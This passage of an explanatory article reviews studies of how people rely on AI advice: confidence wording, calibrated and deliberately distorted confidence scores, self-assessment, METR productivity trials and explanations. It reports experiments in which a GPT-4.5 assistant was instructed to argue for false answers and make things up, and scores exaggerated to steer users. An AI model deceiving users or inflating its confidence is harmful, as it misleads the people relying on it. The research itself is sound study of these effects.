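Suppose an update raises the AI's accuracy to 92%. The AI now makes only two mistakes on refunds but six new ones on discounts. The developer still checks refunds and accepts everything else, so the team gets 18 + 74 = 92 right, six fewer than before, even though the AI's accuracy rose by seven points. If all eight remaining mistakes had been in refund code, the team would have stayed at 98. Anyone who updates an AI should therefore compare the two versions' accuracy and also count the cases that the old version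 got right and the new one gets wrong.

People may start with the wrong idea of where a language model will fail. MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people* describes research led by Keyon Vafa, which found that people generalise from what they have seen a language model do, just as they would with a person. If a friend is fussy about grammar, for example, we expect them to be good at constructing sentences too. This works for friends because human abilities tend to go together, but a model that answers a hard question well may still fail at an easier one.

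### Agreement as a sign of accuracy

Without feedback, people can compare the AI's answers only with what they already believe. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) discusses an earlier study in which people could tell good advisers from bad ones without feedback, largely by trusting advisers who confidently agreed with them.

How well this works depends on how good the person's own answers are. Take yes-or-no questions that the person gets right with probability $p$ and the AI with probability $a$. If their mistakes are independent,

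$$P(\text{agree}) = pa + (1-p)(1-a) = (1-p) + (2p-1)\,a$$

Someone who is right 90% of the time will agree with a perfect AI in 90% of cases and with a coin-tossing one in 50%, a difference that is easy to notice. For someone who is right 60% of the time, the rates are 60% and 50%, which are hard to tell apart without a long record. Someone who is guessing will agree with the AI in 50% of cases however good it is, and someone who is wrong more often than right will agree less with a better AI. Agreement is therefore least informative for the people who most need the AI's help. It can also be too reassuring if the person and the AI tend to make the same mistakes.

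### Assistants that are always wrong

Jones and colleagues tested whether people notice when an assistant is consistently wrong. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and got about half of them right. They then discussed five of the questions, for up to five minutes each, with an assistant based on the language model GPT-4.5. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for and allowed it to make things up. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's original answer.

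The researchers made sure that participants could not judge the assistant's accuracy by how often it agreed with them. Each participant had been right about two of the first four questions, and the assistant disagreed with them on two, whether it was always right or always wrong. Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation and others did not. The table gives the share who adopted the assistant's answer to the fifth question.

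| Experiment | Correct answers shown? | Assistant always right before | Half right | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (123 students) | yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 (128 students) | no | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 (106 students) | yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3 (97 students) | no | 38% | not tested | 48% |

With feedback, people relied less on the assistant that had been wrong. Without it, the assistant's record made no significant difference. The second experiment alone would be weak evidence for that lack of difference, because its fifth question was the one each participant felt least sure about. Nearly 90% of people gave in, which left little room for a good record to increase reliance. The third experiment avoids this problem by using a fifth question that the participant had answered correctly with very high confidence, so everyone who switched was making a mistake. Participants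 were also randomly assigned to receive feedback or not. Groups of about 50 could miss a moderate effect of the record, but in the two groups without feedback, people relied more on the assistant that had been wrong, the opposite of what such an effect would predict.

People were more likely to resist false arguments than true ones. In the first conversations of experiments 1 and 2, before the assistant had a track record, it persuaded 84% of the participants it disagreed with when it argued for the truth and 57% when it argued for a falsehood. Many people therefore rejected a false claim about a question they felt sure of. Without feedback, though, they did not seem to conclude that the assistant was unreliable in general. After experiment 2, participants rated the always-wrong assistant as mistaken more often than the always-right one (4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale), but they had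 relied on both equally. Either their suspicion was too weak to act on, or their ratings reflected how often they had disagreed with the assistant.

Feedback helped only partly. In experiment 1, 61% of participants accepted the assistant's fifth answer after seeing it get the first four wrong. Participants were so unsure of their own answers that random switching would have produced about 40% acceptance. They also could not say why the assistant had been wrong, and rated honest error and deliberate deception as about equally likely.

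Trust in the assistant mostly started high and fell when people saw mistakes. In a fourth experiment, in which everyone got feedback, the researchers compared GPT-5 with human advisers. GPT-5 persuaded 90% of people when its record was perfect and 55% when it was mixed. For human advisers the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance. People seem to give an AI more credit for having been right than they give a person.

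These assistants were instructed to persuade, unlike a coding agent that misreads a brief. The adoption rates are therefore probably higher than they would be for ordinary mistakes, and the researchers treat them as an upper limit. The result about feedback depends less on persuasion. In experiment 3, other participants saw only a one-line message with the assistant's answer. With feedback, 25% followed it when the assistant had a good record and 6% when it had a bad one. Without feedback, the figures were 19% and 16%.

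### How sure a language model sounds

People also judge a language model's accuracy by its wording, which often doesn't reflect the probabilities the model gives its answers. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared the two in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. They measured a model's internal confidence as the probability it gave to its chosen answer. For short-answer trivia questions, they asked the model whether its answer was true and used the probability it gave to "true". Each of the 301 participants then saw 40 questions with the model's explanations, but not the probabilities, and estimated how likely each answer was to be right.

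People were generally too confident in the models, and they were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. On the discrimination score, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the models' internal confidence did much better:

| Model and type of question | Model's internal confidence | People's confidence in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
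| GPT-4o, short answer | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The choice of questions may partly explain why people were overconfident in the models. The researchers picked questions that covered the whole range of the models' confidence, so the models got only 50% to 63% right. Someone who judged by everyday experience with chatbots would probably have expected more. But the choice of questions cannot explain the difference in how well the models' confidence and people's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, because both were rating the same answers.

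In a second set of experiments, the researchers varied the wording and length of the explanations. People's confidence was highest when the text began with "I am sure", lower with "I am somewhat sure", and lowest with "I am not sure". Long explanations (typically 64 to 115 words) also inspired more confidence than short ones (24 to 34 words), and short ones more than a nine-word statement of just the answer and the model's confidence. The extra words did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their discrimination score was about the same with long explanations (0.54) as with the nine-word statement (0.57). Steyvers and colleagues suggest that people read the explanations superficially and used length as a sign of quality.

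They offer two possible reasons why the models sounded surer than they were. One is that companies train models on people's preferences, and people prefer long, detailed answers. The other is that a model that has already committed to an answer may produce whatever text best fits it. Either could also apply to newer models, but the experiments used older ones, so the size of the gap may have changed.

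The gap was narrower when the wording matched the model's internal confidence. The researchers found this by reanalyzing their data rather than by building a system that matched the two. They kept only the cases in which the wording happened to match, so "I am not sure" appeared only when the model's confidence was low. In these cases people were better calibrated and better at picking out the wrong answers.

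However, they did not get better at answering the multiple-choice questions themselves, because most of them did not know the subjects. When they overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model would have been right 39% of the time. Knowing that an answer is doubtful helps only if the person can work out a better one, look one up or ask someone else.

### Displayed confidence scores

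A more direct solution is to display the AI's confidence as a number or a label. This works only if the displayed confidence is accurate, and people can rarely tell whether it is. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) asked 126 people to identify cities from photographs. Participants gave a first answer, saw the AI's suggestion and confidence, and could then change their answer. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, but its average displayed confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

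| Average displayed confidence | Suggestions adopted | Gain in accuracy from the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (underconfident) | 40% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (calibrated) | 57% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (overconfident) | 70% | 7.2 points |

A calibrated display led to clearly better results. Only 29% of people with the underconfident AI and 26% of those with the overconfident one recognised the problem, and most thought the confidence was about right. Even careful people could miss it. If an AI is right 70% of the time, someone who knows every correct answer and keeps perfect records still needs about 84 cases before a ten-point gap between its confidence and its accuracy equals twice the standard error.

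A second experiment gave another 126 people more help. During the practice phase, they learned whether the AI was overconfident or underconfident, whether each answer was right and how well the AI had done overall. About three-quarters now recognised the miscalibration, and those with the overconfident AI accepted less wrong advice. But they also lost trust in its predictions, which were as accurate as before, and rejected more good advice. Overall, their results did not improve significantly. Because people received all this information together, the experiment cannot show whether the warning or seeing individual mistakes lowered their trust. Many seem to have marked down the whole system, when ideally they would have corrected only the confidence it displayed, for example by treating 80% as 70%.

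*Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger difference. The study gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles and advice from a scripted AI that was right on ten. Each piece of advice was labelled high, medium or low confidence. After people saw the advice, their accuracy rose by 20 percentage points when the label fitted (right advice with high confidence, or wrong advice with low confidence), but by only two points when it did not.

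Fregosi and colleagues call these conditions "calibrated" and "miscalibrated", but calibration describes a whole set of answers, so a single answer can't be calibrated or miscalibrated. The experiment is closer to a test of discrimination. It compares cases where a label happened to help with cases where it happened to mislead, and every participant saw both kinds from the same AI. The 18-point difference therefore does not show how much a company would gain by calibrating its scores.

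People in the experiment responded strongly to the confidence labels. They were more likely to give up a right answer for wrong advice when the advice was labeled high-confidence. When people started with a wrong answer and got right advice, most corrected their mistake if the advice was labeled high-confidence, but they usually still ended with a wrong answer if it was labeled low-confidence.

### Why a calibrated score may not be enough

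Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, proved that even a perfectly calibrated confidence score can lead a rational person who has their own information to make worse decisions than they could have made. They assume that a rational person will be at least as willing to act as before if the AI's confidence goes up and their own doesn't go down.

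Suppose an AI estimates the chance that a piece of code is faulty. It gives 60% to code that looks odd and 40% to code that looks ordinary. The developer is also worried about some of the code. With odd-looking code, the worry comes from the same odd look and adds nothing. With ordinary-looking code, it comes from something the developer knows about the client and the AI does not. In 400 pieces of code, the faults are as follows:

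| AI's displayed chance of a fault | Developer not worried | Developer worried |
|---|---|---|
| 40% (ordinary-looking code) | 10 of 100 faulty | 70 of 100 faulty |
| 60% (odd-looking code) | 60 of 100 faulty | 60 of 100 faulty |

The AI is perfectly calibrated, since its figures match the actual fault rates of 80 in 200 pieces in the upper row and 120 in 200 in the lower row. The developer's worry is also informative, because 65% of the pieces that worry the developer are faulty, compared with 35% of the rest. But among the pieces that worry the developer, those given a higher figure by the AI are less likely to be faulty.

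Suppose rewriting a faulty piece saves 35 minutes of later trouble and rewriting a sound one wastes 65 minutes. Rewriting is then worthwhile only if the chance of a fault is above 65%. The best policy is to rewrite the 100 pieces where the developer is worried and the AI's figure is 40%. Of these, 70 are faulty and 30 are sound, so rewriting them saves 70 × 35 − 30 × 65 = 500 minutes. A developer who follows the simple rule can't rewrite only these pieces. If they rewrite code at 40%, they must also rewrite it at 60% when equally worried, which loses the 500 minutes they saved. At best they break even, for example by ignoring both signals and rewriting nothing.

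Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez therefore propose a further condition, *human alignment*. Let $b$ be the AI's confidence that the code is faulty and $h$ the person's. Whenever $b \le b'$ and $h \le h'$, the scores should satisfy

$$P(\text{fault} \mid b, h) \le P(\text{fault} \mid b', h')$$

If neither the AI nor the person becomes less confident of a fault, a fault should not become less likely. The code example breaks this condition, because the chance of a fault falls from 70% to 60% as the AI's figure rises. One way to meet the condition is to calibrate the AI separately for each level of the person's confidence. The AI would then show 10% or 60% to an unworried developer and 70% or 60% to a worried one, and the developer could rewrite everything above 65%. The researchers proved that a simple rule like this can always achieve the best possible result if the scores are perfectly aligned.

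The proof shows that calibrated scores can fail in this way, but not how often they do. To see whether this failure matters in practice, the researchers reanalysed 15,063 predictions by 471 people on four tasks: dating paintings, detecting sarcasm, recognising cities and guessing incomes from census data. The AI's scores were closest to aligned on the city task, the only one where people with the AI outperformed the AI alone.

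This is weak support. The advantage for the cities on the discrimination score was only 0.3 points (84.7% against 84.4%). People came within 0.1 points of the AI on the census task, which had the worst alignment, and fell furthest behind it on the paintings, which had the second best. The tasks also differed in many other ways, and Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call for caution until someone compares aligned and unaligned scores on the same task.

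### Scores that are wrong on purpose

If people give an AI too little weight, exaggerating its confidence might correct for that. Suppose that, in the biased Bayesian model, someone gives the AI half the weight it deserves. If the AI is 67% sure (odds of two to one), it would have to display 80% (four to one) to move them as far as it should.

Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, tested this idea on the same four kinds of task. Their "AI" advice was the average answer of earlier participants, shown with roughly calibrated confidence. In a first round, people changed their response after only about half of the advice. The researchers used these data to model how people respond to advice, then searched for the display that would make people's final answers most accurate. The resulting display kept the AI's recommendations but showed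 more confidence in them.

In new experiments with 50 people per task, the AI's advice improved accuracy more on nearly every task when people saw the exaggerated confidence scores instead of the original ones. In a repeat with British participants, final accuracy was 8.5 points higher for paintings and 1.7 points higher for cities. The gains were largest where the advice was most accurate.

That pattern suggests the method worked mainly by making people follow the AI more. This helps when the AI is clearly better than its users, as it was for paintings, where the AI was right 90% of the time and people alone about 64%. The pattern does not show that people got better at spotting bad advice, and if the AI were less accurate, following it more could do harm. In the city-photo study, where the AI was right 70% of the time, people with the overconfident display followed it more but gained less.

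*Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (November 2026) found a different kind of benefit from the opposite distortion, in which the AI's probabilities are too cautious. In the study, 300 novices judged how likely it was that pictures of white blood cells showed blasts, immature cells that can be a sign of cancer. They first did 100 cases with the correct answers shown, then practised with an AI's prediction displayed after each case, and finally took a test without the AI. The AI was about 94% accurate for every group. One group saw its original, cautious probabilities, another saw well-calibrated probabilities, which were more extreme, and a third saw only its verdicts.

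Only the cautious display improved people's calibration in the final test. Among people who saw it, the calibration part of the Brier score, where zero is perfect, fell from about 0.06 to 0.04. When they were 90% sure that a cell was a blast, they were right roughly two-thirds of the time at the start and about 77% of the time by the end. All three groups became about three points more accurate, with no clear differences between them. People who saw the cautious display had mostly learned to be less sure in general, and there was little evidence that they had learned which cells were difficult.

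The test measured people's judgement after they had stopped using the AI, so this finding is about what the display taught them. It does not show that an underconfident display improves decisions while people are using the AI, and the city-photo study suggests the opposite. Together with Vodrahalli and colleagues' result, it means that the best number to display depends on its purpose. The best number may be 94% for describing the AI accurately, higher for encouraging people to follow it, and lower for teaching them caution.

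A user will probably read "90%" to mean that the AI is right nine times out of ten. Vodrahalli and colleagues concede that their altered scores can mislead users and that the method is not suitable for practical use. Exaggerating the scores may also stop working once people find out. Li and colleagues' participants lost trust in an AI's predictions when they learned that it was overconfident, although the predictions were as good as before. A hospital that used inflated scores to decide which scans need a second opinion would send too few for one.

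Scores calibrated to the person's own confidence avoid this conflict in principle. Each score is still a true frequency, but only among cases where the person is equally confident. This method requires people to state their confidence before they see the AI's, and developers need enough past cases at each level of the person's confidence to calibrate the scores.

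## Judging one's own ability and the help AI gives

Someone who knows exactly how accurate an AI is can still rely on it too much or too little if they misjudge their own accuracy. When the person and the AI disagree, it makes sense to go with whichever is more likely to be right, so misjudging the accuracy of either can lead to the wrong choice.

Suppose a developer correctly judges 60% of the code they review, an AI reviewer correctly judges 75%, and their mistakes are independent. If each verdict is either "correct" or "faulty", they will disagree on about 45 pieces of code in 100, and the AI will be right on 30 of those. A developer who can't tell which of the AI's verdicts to doubt should follow all of them and get 75 right. But a developer who believes their own accuracy is 80% will keep their own verdicts and get 60 right. So will one who knows their own accuracy but thinks the AI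 is right only half the time. The first developer needs to correct their estimate of their own accuracy, and the second their estimate of the AI's.

Errors in judging one's own accuracy and the AI's can cancel out, so correcting only one of them can make reliance worse. For example, a developer who is right 60% of the time might estimate their own accuracy at 80% and the AI's at 90%, when the AI's is really 75%. They overestimate both but still follow the AI, which is more accurate than they are. If someone corrects only their estimate of the AI, they will rely on their own judgement instead, and their accuracy will drop from 75% to 60%.

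### Overestimating oneself

*Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) tested whether people who overestimate themselves rely too little on AI. In the study, 249 people answered logic questions with four possible answers each, in two batches of six. For each question, they gave an answer, saw an AI's suggestion and then gave a final answer. The AI was right on four questions in each batch. After each batch, participants estimated how many of their final answers were right.

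In the first batch, 101 people overestimated their score. When they disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer 32% of the time, compared with 53% for people who estimated their score accurately. They got 45% of their final answers right, compared with 61% for the accurate group. The researchers concluded that overestimating oneself leads to under-reliance on AI.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the researchers grouped people by the gap between their estimated and actual scores. Suppose two people both expect to get four questions right. One accepts the AI's good advice and gets five, while the other rejects it and gets three. The first counts as an underestimator and the second as an overestimator, although both gave the same estimate. Rejecting good advice may therefore have put people in the overestimating group, whereas the researchers' explanation is that overestimating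 themselves led people to reject good advice.

The overestimators were not simply stubborn either. When they started with the right answer and the AI suggested a wrong one, they kept their answer only 27% of the time, compared with 41% for people with accurate estimates. Too much faith in oneself should have the opposite effect. (The AI gave only two wrong suggestions per batch, so these percentages are very noisy.)

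About half the participants got a tutorial between the batches, with four practice questions, the correct answers, and an explanation of any wrong choice they made. The table shows results for participants whose first estimate was inaccurate, using the two ratios introduced earlier for following right advice (RAIR) and keeping right answers (RSR).

| First estimate | Accuracy before and after | RAIR before and after | RSR before and after |
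|---|---|---|---|
| Too high (50 people) | 46%, 51% | 24%, 36% | 29%, 52% |
| Too low (37 people) | 73%, 55% | 68%, 45% | 72%, 30% |

After the tutorial, these people's estimates of their own scores were off by an average of 1.14 questions, down from 1.67. But those who had underestimated themselves did much worse, while the gains among those who had overestimated themselves were not statistically significant. The AI was wrong on two of the four practice questions, and He and colleagues suggest that seeing this may have convinced the underestimators that they were better than the AI.

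A simpler explanation is that luck evened out. People who underestimated their performance had often done unusually well in the first batch, and those who overestimated it had often done unusually badly. With only six questions per batch, both groups would probably have moved towards the average without any tutorial. The errors in their estimates would probably have shrunk too, because the analysis left out everyone whose first estimate was exactly right. A fairer test compares everyone randomly assigned to the tutorial with everyone who did not get it. That comparison showed no significant effect on accuracy or reliance in the second batch.

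### Three ways to calibrate self-confidence

People can estimate their total score accurately and still not know which of their answers to change. In *Are You Really Sure?*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024) therefore looked at confidence in individual answers. They argue that when a person disagrees with an AI, a mismatch between confidence and correctness leads to mistakes. The person may accept bad advice when they are right but unsure, or ignore good advice when they are wrong but sure.

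Participants used personal details, such as age, education and occupation, to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. In a first study with 94 people, those with worse-calibrated confidence had higher rates of both over-reliance (a correlation of 0.34) and under-reliance (0.40). However, these rates counted wrong final answers, so people who were bad at the task would tend to have higher rates of both, however well calibrated their confidence was.

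The researchers then tried three ways of improving calibration with 241 people, who worked without an AI:

- *Think the opposite*: before stating their confidence, people named details that pointed to the other answer and explained why they might be wrong.
- *Thinking in bets*: people could bet up to ten coins on each prediction, with the coins convertible into a small bonus.
- *Calibration feedback*: people first made 20 extra predictions. After each one, they learned the right answer and whether they had been over- or underconfident. At the end, they saw a chart of their confidence against their accuracy.

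Thinking of the opposite, getting feedback and betting all led to more accurate predictions than those of a control group. The first two also improved calibration, but betting had no clear effect on it. People found thinking of the opposite more mentally demanding than the other methods, while feedback takes extra time and requires cases with known answers. The control group had the worst calibration, yet its members rated their own confidence as more appropriate than people in the feedback and think-the-opposite groups rated theirs. This is another reason not to measure calibration by asking people whether they are well calibrated.

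In the third study, 117 people made their own predictions and then saw an AI's, along with its confidence. The AI was right 75% of the time. People who had received calibration feedback were more likely to side with whichever of the two was more confident. They under-relied on the AI less and their final answers were more accurate, but their over-reliance did not clearly change. Comparing confidence is a good rule on average, but they made more errors when the AI's confidence was high for a wrong answer or low for a right one.

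It is unclear how much of the improvement came from better reliance. The feedback group had practised on cases with known answers and were already right 78% of the time before they saw the AI's advice. Seeing the advice did not significantly raise their accuracy. They also did not clearly do better than the other groups on cases where they initially disagreed with the AI, which is where reliance matters. Ma and colleagues may mainly have shown that practice with feedback makes people better at predicting incomes.

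### Who benefits from calibration

In *Beyond Awareness*, Cau and Spano (2025) used the same task and similar feedback. In their first study, 116 of 128 people were overconfident by more than five percentage points, and only one was underconfident by that much. Because each person made only 20 predictions, luck could produce a gap of that size, but luck alone would have produced about as many underconfident people as overconfident ones.

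In the second study, 159 people made 20 predictions with feedback and then 20 more under one of three conditions. One group had no AI. Another made a prediction, saw the AI's and could then change their answer. The third got help whose form depended on their confidence and accuracy in the first 20 predictions. For example, the system might show an overconfident person the AI's answer straight away when the AI's confidence was high.

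| Second phase | Accuracy before and after | Calibration error before and after |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62.3%, 60.4% | 0.19, 0.19 |
| AI after own answer | 62.9%, 70.3% | 0.19, 0.09 |
| Personalised AI | 60.7%, 67.1% | 0.22, 0.13 |

Without an AI, people were no more accurate or better calibrated after the feedback ended than while they were receiving it. Everyone got the feedback, so the study can't show how they would have done without it, but the result makes a lasting benefit look less likely. The personalised help was not clearly better than the ordinary help.

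People who saw the AI's advice after answering became much better calibrated, apparently by copying it. Among those who had been overconfident in the first phase, 88% of final answers matched the AI's, and 86% of the AI's wrong answers led to wrong final answers. The AI's confidence was well calibrated, so people who copied both its answers and its confidence would look well calibrated too. Their calibration would depend on the AI's and could disappear when they worked alone.

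The benefits also varied with how people like to think. Cau and Spano measured actively open-minded thinking, which includes a willingness to weigh evidence against one's favoured belief and to consider other people's opinions. People who scored high on it were more accurate in the second phase. They also agreed with the AI more often, which may explain part of their advantage, since the AI was more accurate than most of them. People who scored high on need for cognition, a liking for mentally demanding work, rated their own performance higher but were no more accurate. An employer choosing people to supervise an AI might therefore do better to look for open-mindedness than for enjoyment of hard problems.

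### How AI use changes self-assessment

Using AI can also change how well people think they have done. Usually, people who are bad at a task overestimate themselves more than people who are good at it, a pattern called the *Dunning–Kruger effect*. In *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues examined how people assess themselves when they use AI. The Boston radio station WBUR (2026) reported that almost everyone who used AI overestimated their performance, whatever their skill. If so, skilled people lose the more realistic view of their own work that they normally have.

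The results of He, Kuiper and Gadiraju's experiment are less one-sided. Everyone had an AI's advice, and 46 of the 63 lowest scorers overestimated themselves, compared with only 7 of the 63 highest scorers. One possible reason is that all participants had to answer each question themselves first, which gave them some idea of how hard it was.

AI use doesn't inflate every kind of self-assessment. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) compared how well 704 people predicted their scores on a six-question final test. On average, people in every group underestimated themselves, by 0.93 questions without AI and 0.53 with ordinary AI help, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant. The groups also did not differ clearly in discrimination, which was 0.75 without AI and 0.70 with it, where 0.5 is chance.

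The strongest distortion comes from experiments in which the AI was nearly always wrong. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) report five experiments with 3,132 people. The researchers asked six questions about visual details in films, such as what vehicle a character drives, and participants could always decline to answer. Some participants could consult an AI, while others saw its answer automatically.

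| Measure (no money at stake) | Without AI | With AI | Where measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" or no answer | 44% | 3% | second experiment |
| Right answers | 27.5% | 9.2% | average across several experiments |
| Confidence, from 0 to 100 | 29.6 | 75.9 | third experiment |

The researchers deliberately chose questions that their language model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong. If the AI were usually right, following it would be sensible, and the researchers would have had trouble telling good delegation from blind acceptance. Because the questions were chosen this way, the drop in accuracy doesn't show how AI affects accuracy in general. Newer models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 often answered the same questions correctly, although all the newer models the researchers tried got the question about the vehicle wrong. It is also unknown whether people would stop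 saying "I don't know" to the same extent if the AI were usually right.

In the third experiment, people without AI had an average confidence of 29.6 and got 28% of the answers right, so their confidence roughly matched their accuracy if the ratings are read as percentages. People with AI had an average confidence of 75.9 and got 10% right. They were rating their confidence in their own answers, but many of those answers came from the AI. Their self-confidence had in effect become confidence in the AI, so comparing the two could no longer protect them from relying on it too much.

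This may also explain why so few people declined to answer. Marcoccia and colleagues gave ten cents for each right answer and took away ten cents for each wrong one, so answering paid off for anyone with a better than even chance of being right. Someone who is 76% sure should therefore answer, and their mistake is being so sure. The researchers suggest instead that a fluent answer lowers the threshold at which people decide they know enough, but they measured confidence in only one experiment and can't separate the two explanations.

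People with access to the AI answered more questions but got fewer right, so the AI must have led some of them to miss questions they would have got right alone.

Money helped a little. In the fourth experiment, where people were reminded of the payments before every question, they consulted the AI for 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and their accuracy rose from 11% to 16%. They declined to answer 8% of the time instead of 2%, still far below the 41% among people who had the same payments but no AI. The results were similar in the last experiment, where people saw the AI's answer without asking for it.

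### Knowing how much time AI saves

People may also misjudge how much an AI helps them, because they rarely see how the same job would have gone without it. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) compared developers' beliefs with measured times. The METR researchers recruited 16 developers with an average of five years' experience on their projects, who listed 246 real tasks. For each task, the researchers randomly decided whether the developer could use AI.

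Beforehand, the developers predicted that AI would reduce the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had reduced it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39%. If a task took 119 minutes with AI, the trial's estimate implies that it would have taken 100 minutes without AI, but a developer who believed that AI had cut the time by 20% would guess about 149. Outside experts' predictions were even less accurate, with economists expecting AI to cut the time by 39% and machine-learning experts expecting 38%.

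The measured times came from the developers' own records of how long each task took. Their main difficulty was therefore probably in estimating how long the work would have taken without AI, rather than in noticing how long they had worked. Finishing a task with AI doesn't directly show how long it would have taken without it.

The slowdown itself applies to a narrow setting. The developers knew their code very well, worked on projects with high standards, and mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Becker and colleagues warned that the result did not rule out AI being helpful elsewhere, or later models speeding up the same developers.

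A follow-up that began in August 2025 suggests a speedup, though the results are also consistent with no effect. METR (2026) collected data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers. The ten who had taken part in the first study now took an estimated 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more). The new recruits took an estimated 4% less time (interval from 15% less to 9% more).

METR considers these estimates unreliable, mainly because some developers and tasks were missing from the data. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks for the same reason. One participant completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. Lower pay, at $50 an hour instead of $150, probably made this selection bias worse. Some developers also found it hard to record their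 time because they did other work while waiting for an agent.

The study therefore probably missed the people and tasks for which AI saves the most time, and METR thinks the true speedup is likely larger than its estimates. This is plausible, but the developers chose what to leave out based on how much they expected AI to help. The first study showed that such expectations can be badly wrong, so the size of the missed speedup is unknown.

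METR's next study, published in May 2026, surveyed 349 technical workers about how AI had changed the value of their work. It used three differently worded questions, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times as much value. The median reported gain in speed was threefold. Value may rise less than speed because people use AI for quick jobs they would otherwise have skipped, such as building an unnecessary dashboard.

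The answers to the different questions were moderately correlated, which suggests that people's beliefs were fairly stable but not that they were right. METR looked closely at seven people who had reported at least a tenfold gain on two of the questions. It could inspect public work by two of them, and judged that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group. They may have corrected or overcorrected for the earlier finding, or done different work. The sample was far from random, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded.

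Both the tools and the way developers use them have changed, so the 19% slowdown is not a reliable estimate of the effect of current tools. But the warning about self-reports applies whether AI slows people down or speeds them up. A developer who reports a threefold gain may well be working faster, yet the report is poor evidence of how much faster. According to METR, the 2025 trial is the only study to have compared beliefs and measured times for the same developers, so the size of the error with current tools is unknown.

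## Explanations and transparency

Many AI systems give reasons for their answers or show some of the steps behind them. This is meant to help people spot bad reasons and reject the answers they support. Suppose the billing agent adds a note to its code: "Refunds and cancellations are not charges, so the total leaves both out." A developer who reads this carefully may remember that a refund should lower the total. But the note sounds reasonable, and a developer in a hurry may trust the code more after reading it. So an explanation could reduce over-reliance by exposing mistakes, or increase it by making them more convincing.

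### Explanations that make every answer more convincing

By 2021, several experiments had found that people made better decisions when an AI explained its advice. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, pointed out that the AI in these experiments was much more accurate than the people it advised. In one study on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51.1% of the time, the AI alone 87.0%, and people who saw the AI's advice and explanations 74.6%. The explanations could have helped just by making people agree with the AI more often.

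Bansal and colleagues ran their own experiment with 1,626 people, using questions on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Each participant either judged whether 50 reviews, all of beers or all of books, were positive or negative, or answered 20 questions from the law-school admission test (LSAT). The AI was right on 84% of each set of reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions. In pilot studies, people working alone scored 87% on the beer reviews, 85% on the book reviews and 67% on the LSAT questions.

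Everyone who had the AI's help saw its answer and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation was highlighted words that supported the answer. For the LSAT, it was a short written argument. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks. With the beer reviews, for example, people got 89% right without the highlights and 88% with them.

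Explanations generally made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. When the AI was wrong about a book review, however, people who saw explanations did about 5% better than those who saw only its confidence. Most of these mistakes were easy to spot, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that seeing them made participants warier. Since the AI made only eight mistakes in each set of reviews and seven on the LSAT, the results for wrong advice could depend a lot on which mistakes it made.

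The study also tested an "adaptive" explanation, which highlighted evidence for both answers when the AI was unsure. In each set of reviews, the AI was unsure about 25, including seven of the eight it got wrong. People agreed with the AI less often when it was unsure, but their accuracy did not significantly improve. Because the AI was right about 18 of the 25, doubting all of them equally would have done more harm than good, and people needed help finding the seven mistakes.

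Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested explanations where people had little chance of checking the answer themselves. They showed high-school graduates difficult exam questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry, with answers from a language model. Each participant judged eight answers, four right and four wrong. There were five groups of 25 people, and the published figures imply the following rates:

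| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 8 points |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 65% | 52% | 12 points |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 17 points |
| Full reasoning text | 76% | 55% | 21 points |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 21 points |

In Palod and colleagues' study, the two-sided explanation and the full reasoning text helped people tell right answers from wrong ones equally well, and even the one-sided argument did better than no explanation. These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that only the two-sided explanation really helped. With only about 100 right and 100 wrong answers per group, chance could account for much of the variation. People were least likely to accept wrong answers when given the two-sided explanation, which matters if accepting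 a mistake is worse than rejecting good work.

### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

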